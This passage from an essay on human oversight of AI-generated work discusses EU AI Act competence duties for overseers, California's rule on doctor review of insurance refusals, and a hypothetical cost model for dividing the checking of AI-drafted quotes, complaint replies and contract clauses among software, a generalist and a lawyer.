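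None of this shows that the supply of competent reviewers is shrinking, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that would be hard to show. Data on how people use AI at work mainly show them applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups over short periods. A company could therefore be highly productive for years while its senior staff check the work and nobody learns to replace them.

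### What the law requires of overseers

European law already recognises that overseers need certain abilities, but it is unclear whether they must know the subject. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those for choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Most of this is knowledge about the AI system rather than the subject it is used for.

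Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. "Necessary competence" could include knowing about lending when the system assesses borrowers. But the Act's introductory text emphasises an adequate level of AI literacy, and a bank might argue that a trained generalist is competent enough.

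Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Courts have therefore not yet had to decide what competence means here. The forklift firm would probably have no such duty even then, since drafting a commercial contract is not on the list.

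*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The knowledge condition is hard to meet if some of the risks are knowledge-dependent errors, which a general understanding of the AI system will not reveal.

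Expertise is not enough if people have too little time to use it. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional can refuse, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. That person must also be competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved, so a heart specialist's licence might not be enough for a decision about cancer treatment.

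This law requires someone who knows the subject to make the decision most likely to harm the patient, but still allows software to approve routine requests. It can still fail if the professional doesn't read the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals that software had prepared. Cigna disputed the account.

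### Dividing the checking within one firm

An employer can divide the checking between generalists and specialists. Suppose the forklift firm has grown, and its AI model now produces 600 price quotes, 300 replies to customer complaints and 100 contract clauses each month. The following figures are hypothetical.

Most mistakes in the quotes are wrong prices, which software can find by comparing the quotes with the price list. Bad replies usually contradict themselves or fail to address the complaint, so an office manager can spot them. Most bad clauses contain errors that take legal knowledge to spot, so a lawyer needs to check the clauses.

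Let p be the share of outputs that are right, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, as before. If a check costs r, a missed error costs c and a false alarm costs a, the expected cost per document is

r + (1 − p)(1 − d)c + pfa

A check costs £0.10 by software, £5 by the office manager and £80 by the lawyer. Their false alarm rates are 1%, 10% and 3%, and each false alarm wastes £20 of work. Fixing a caught error costs nothing extra. The table gives the expected cost per document, with catch rates in brackets.

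| Document | Share wrong | Cost of a missed error | No check | Software | Office manager | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price quote | 5% | £200 | £10 | £1 (90%) | £11 (60%) | £82 (90%) |
| Reply to a complaint | 10% | £200 | £20 | £18 (10%) | £13 (70%) | £85 (80%) |
| Contract clause | 5% | £10,000 | £500 | £475 (5%) | £407 (20%) | £131 (90%) |

The cheapest arrangement is to send quotes to the software, replies to the office manager and clauses to the lawyer. This costs about £17,700 a month, including the errors that still get through. Having the office manager check everything costs about £51,100, while checking nothing costs £62,000. Sending everything to the lawyer costs about £87,400, because most of the documents don't justify the fee.

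General judgement helps with only some of the work in this example. The office manager's review saves £7 on each reply but slightly increases the cost of each quote. On clauses, it is better than no review but much worse than the lawyer's. A checklist from the lawyer might raise the manager's catch rate on clauses from 20% to 50%, which would reduce the expected cost to £257 per clause, still nearly twice the cost of using the lawyer. Even without the checklist, the manager would be cheaper than the lawyer if a missed error in a clause cost less than about £2,100.

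The firm also needs someone to decide who should review each document. A reply to a complaint might promise that the firm will pay for any storm damage, which is a legal problem, but the lawyer would not normally see that reply. Software could flag words such as "liability" and "insurance", but it could miss a promise written in ordinary language.

The lawyer could therefore read a random sample of the replies. Suppose one reply in ten contains a legal error, and the lawyer would catch 90% of the errors in the sample. Reading 15 replies would cost £1,200 and give about a 76% chance of finding at least one error. If the lawyer found several, the firm could change its rules for sorting documents.

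This arrangement still needs a lawyer who has learned to judge clauses. To train a successor, the firm could have a trainee draft ten of the 100 clauses each month without AI, and have the lawyer review them as usual. At three hours per clause and £25 an hour, this would cost an extra £750 a month. The firm would get little immediate benefit, and the trainee might leave for a competitor. Each firm could save money by hiring lawyers trained by other firms, but if every firm did this, there would eventually be no experienced lawyers to hire.
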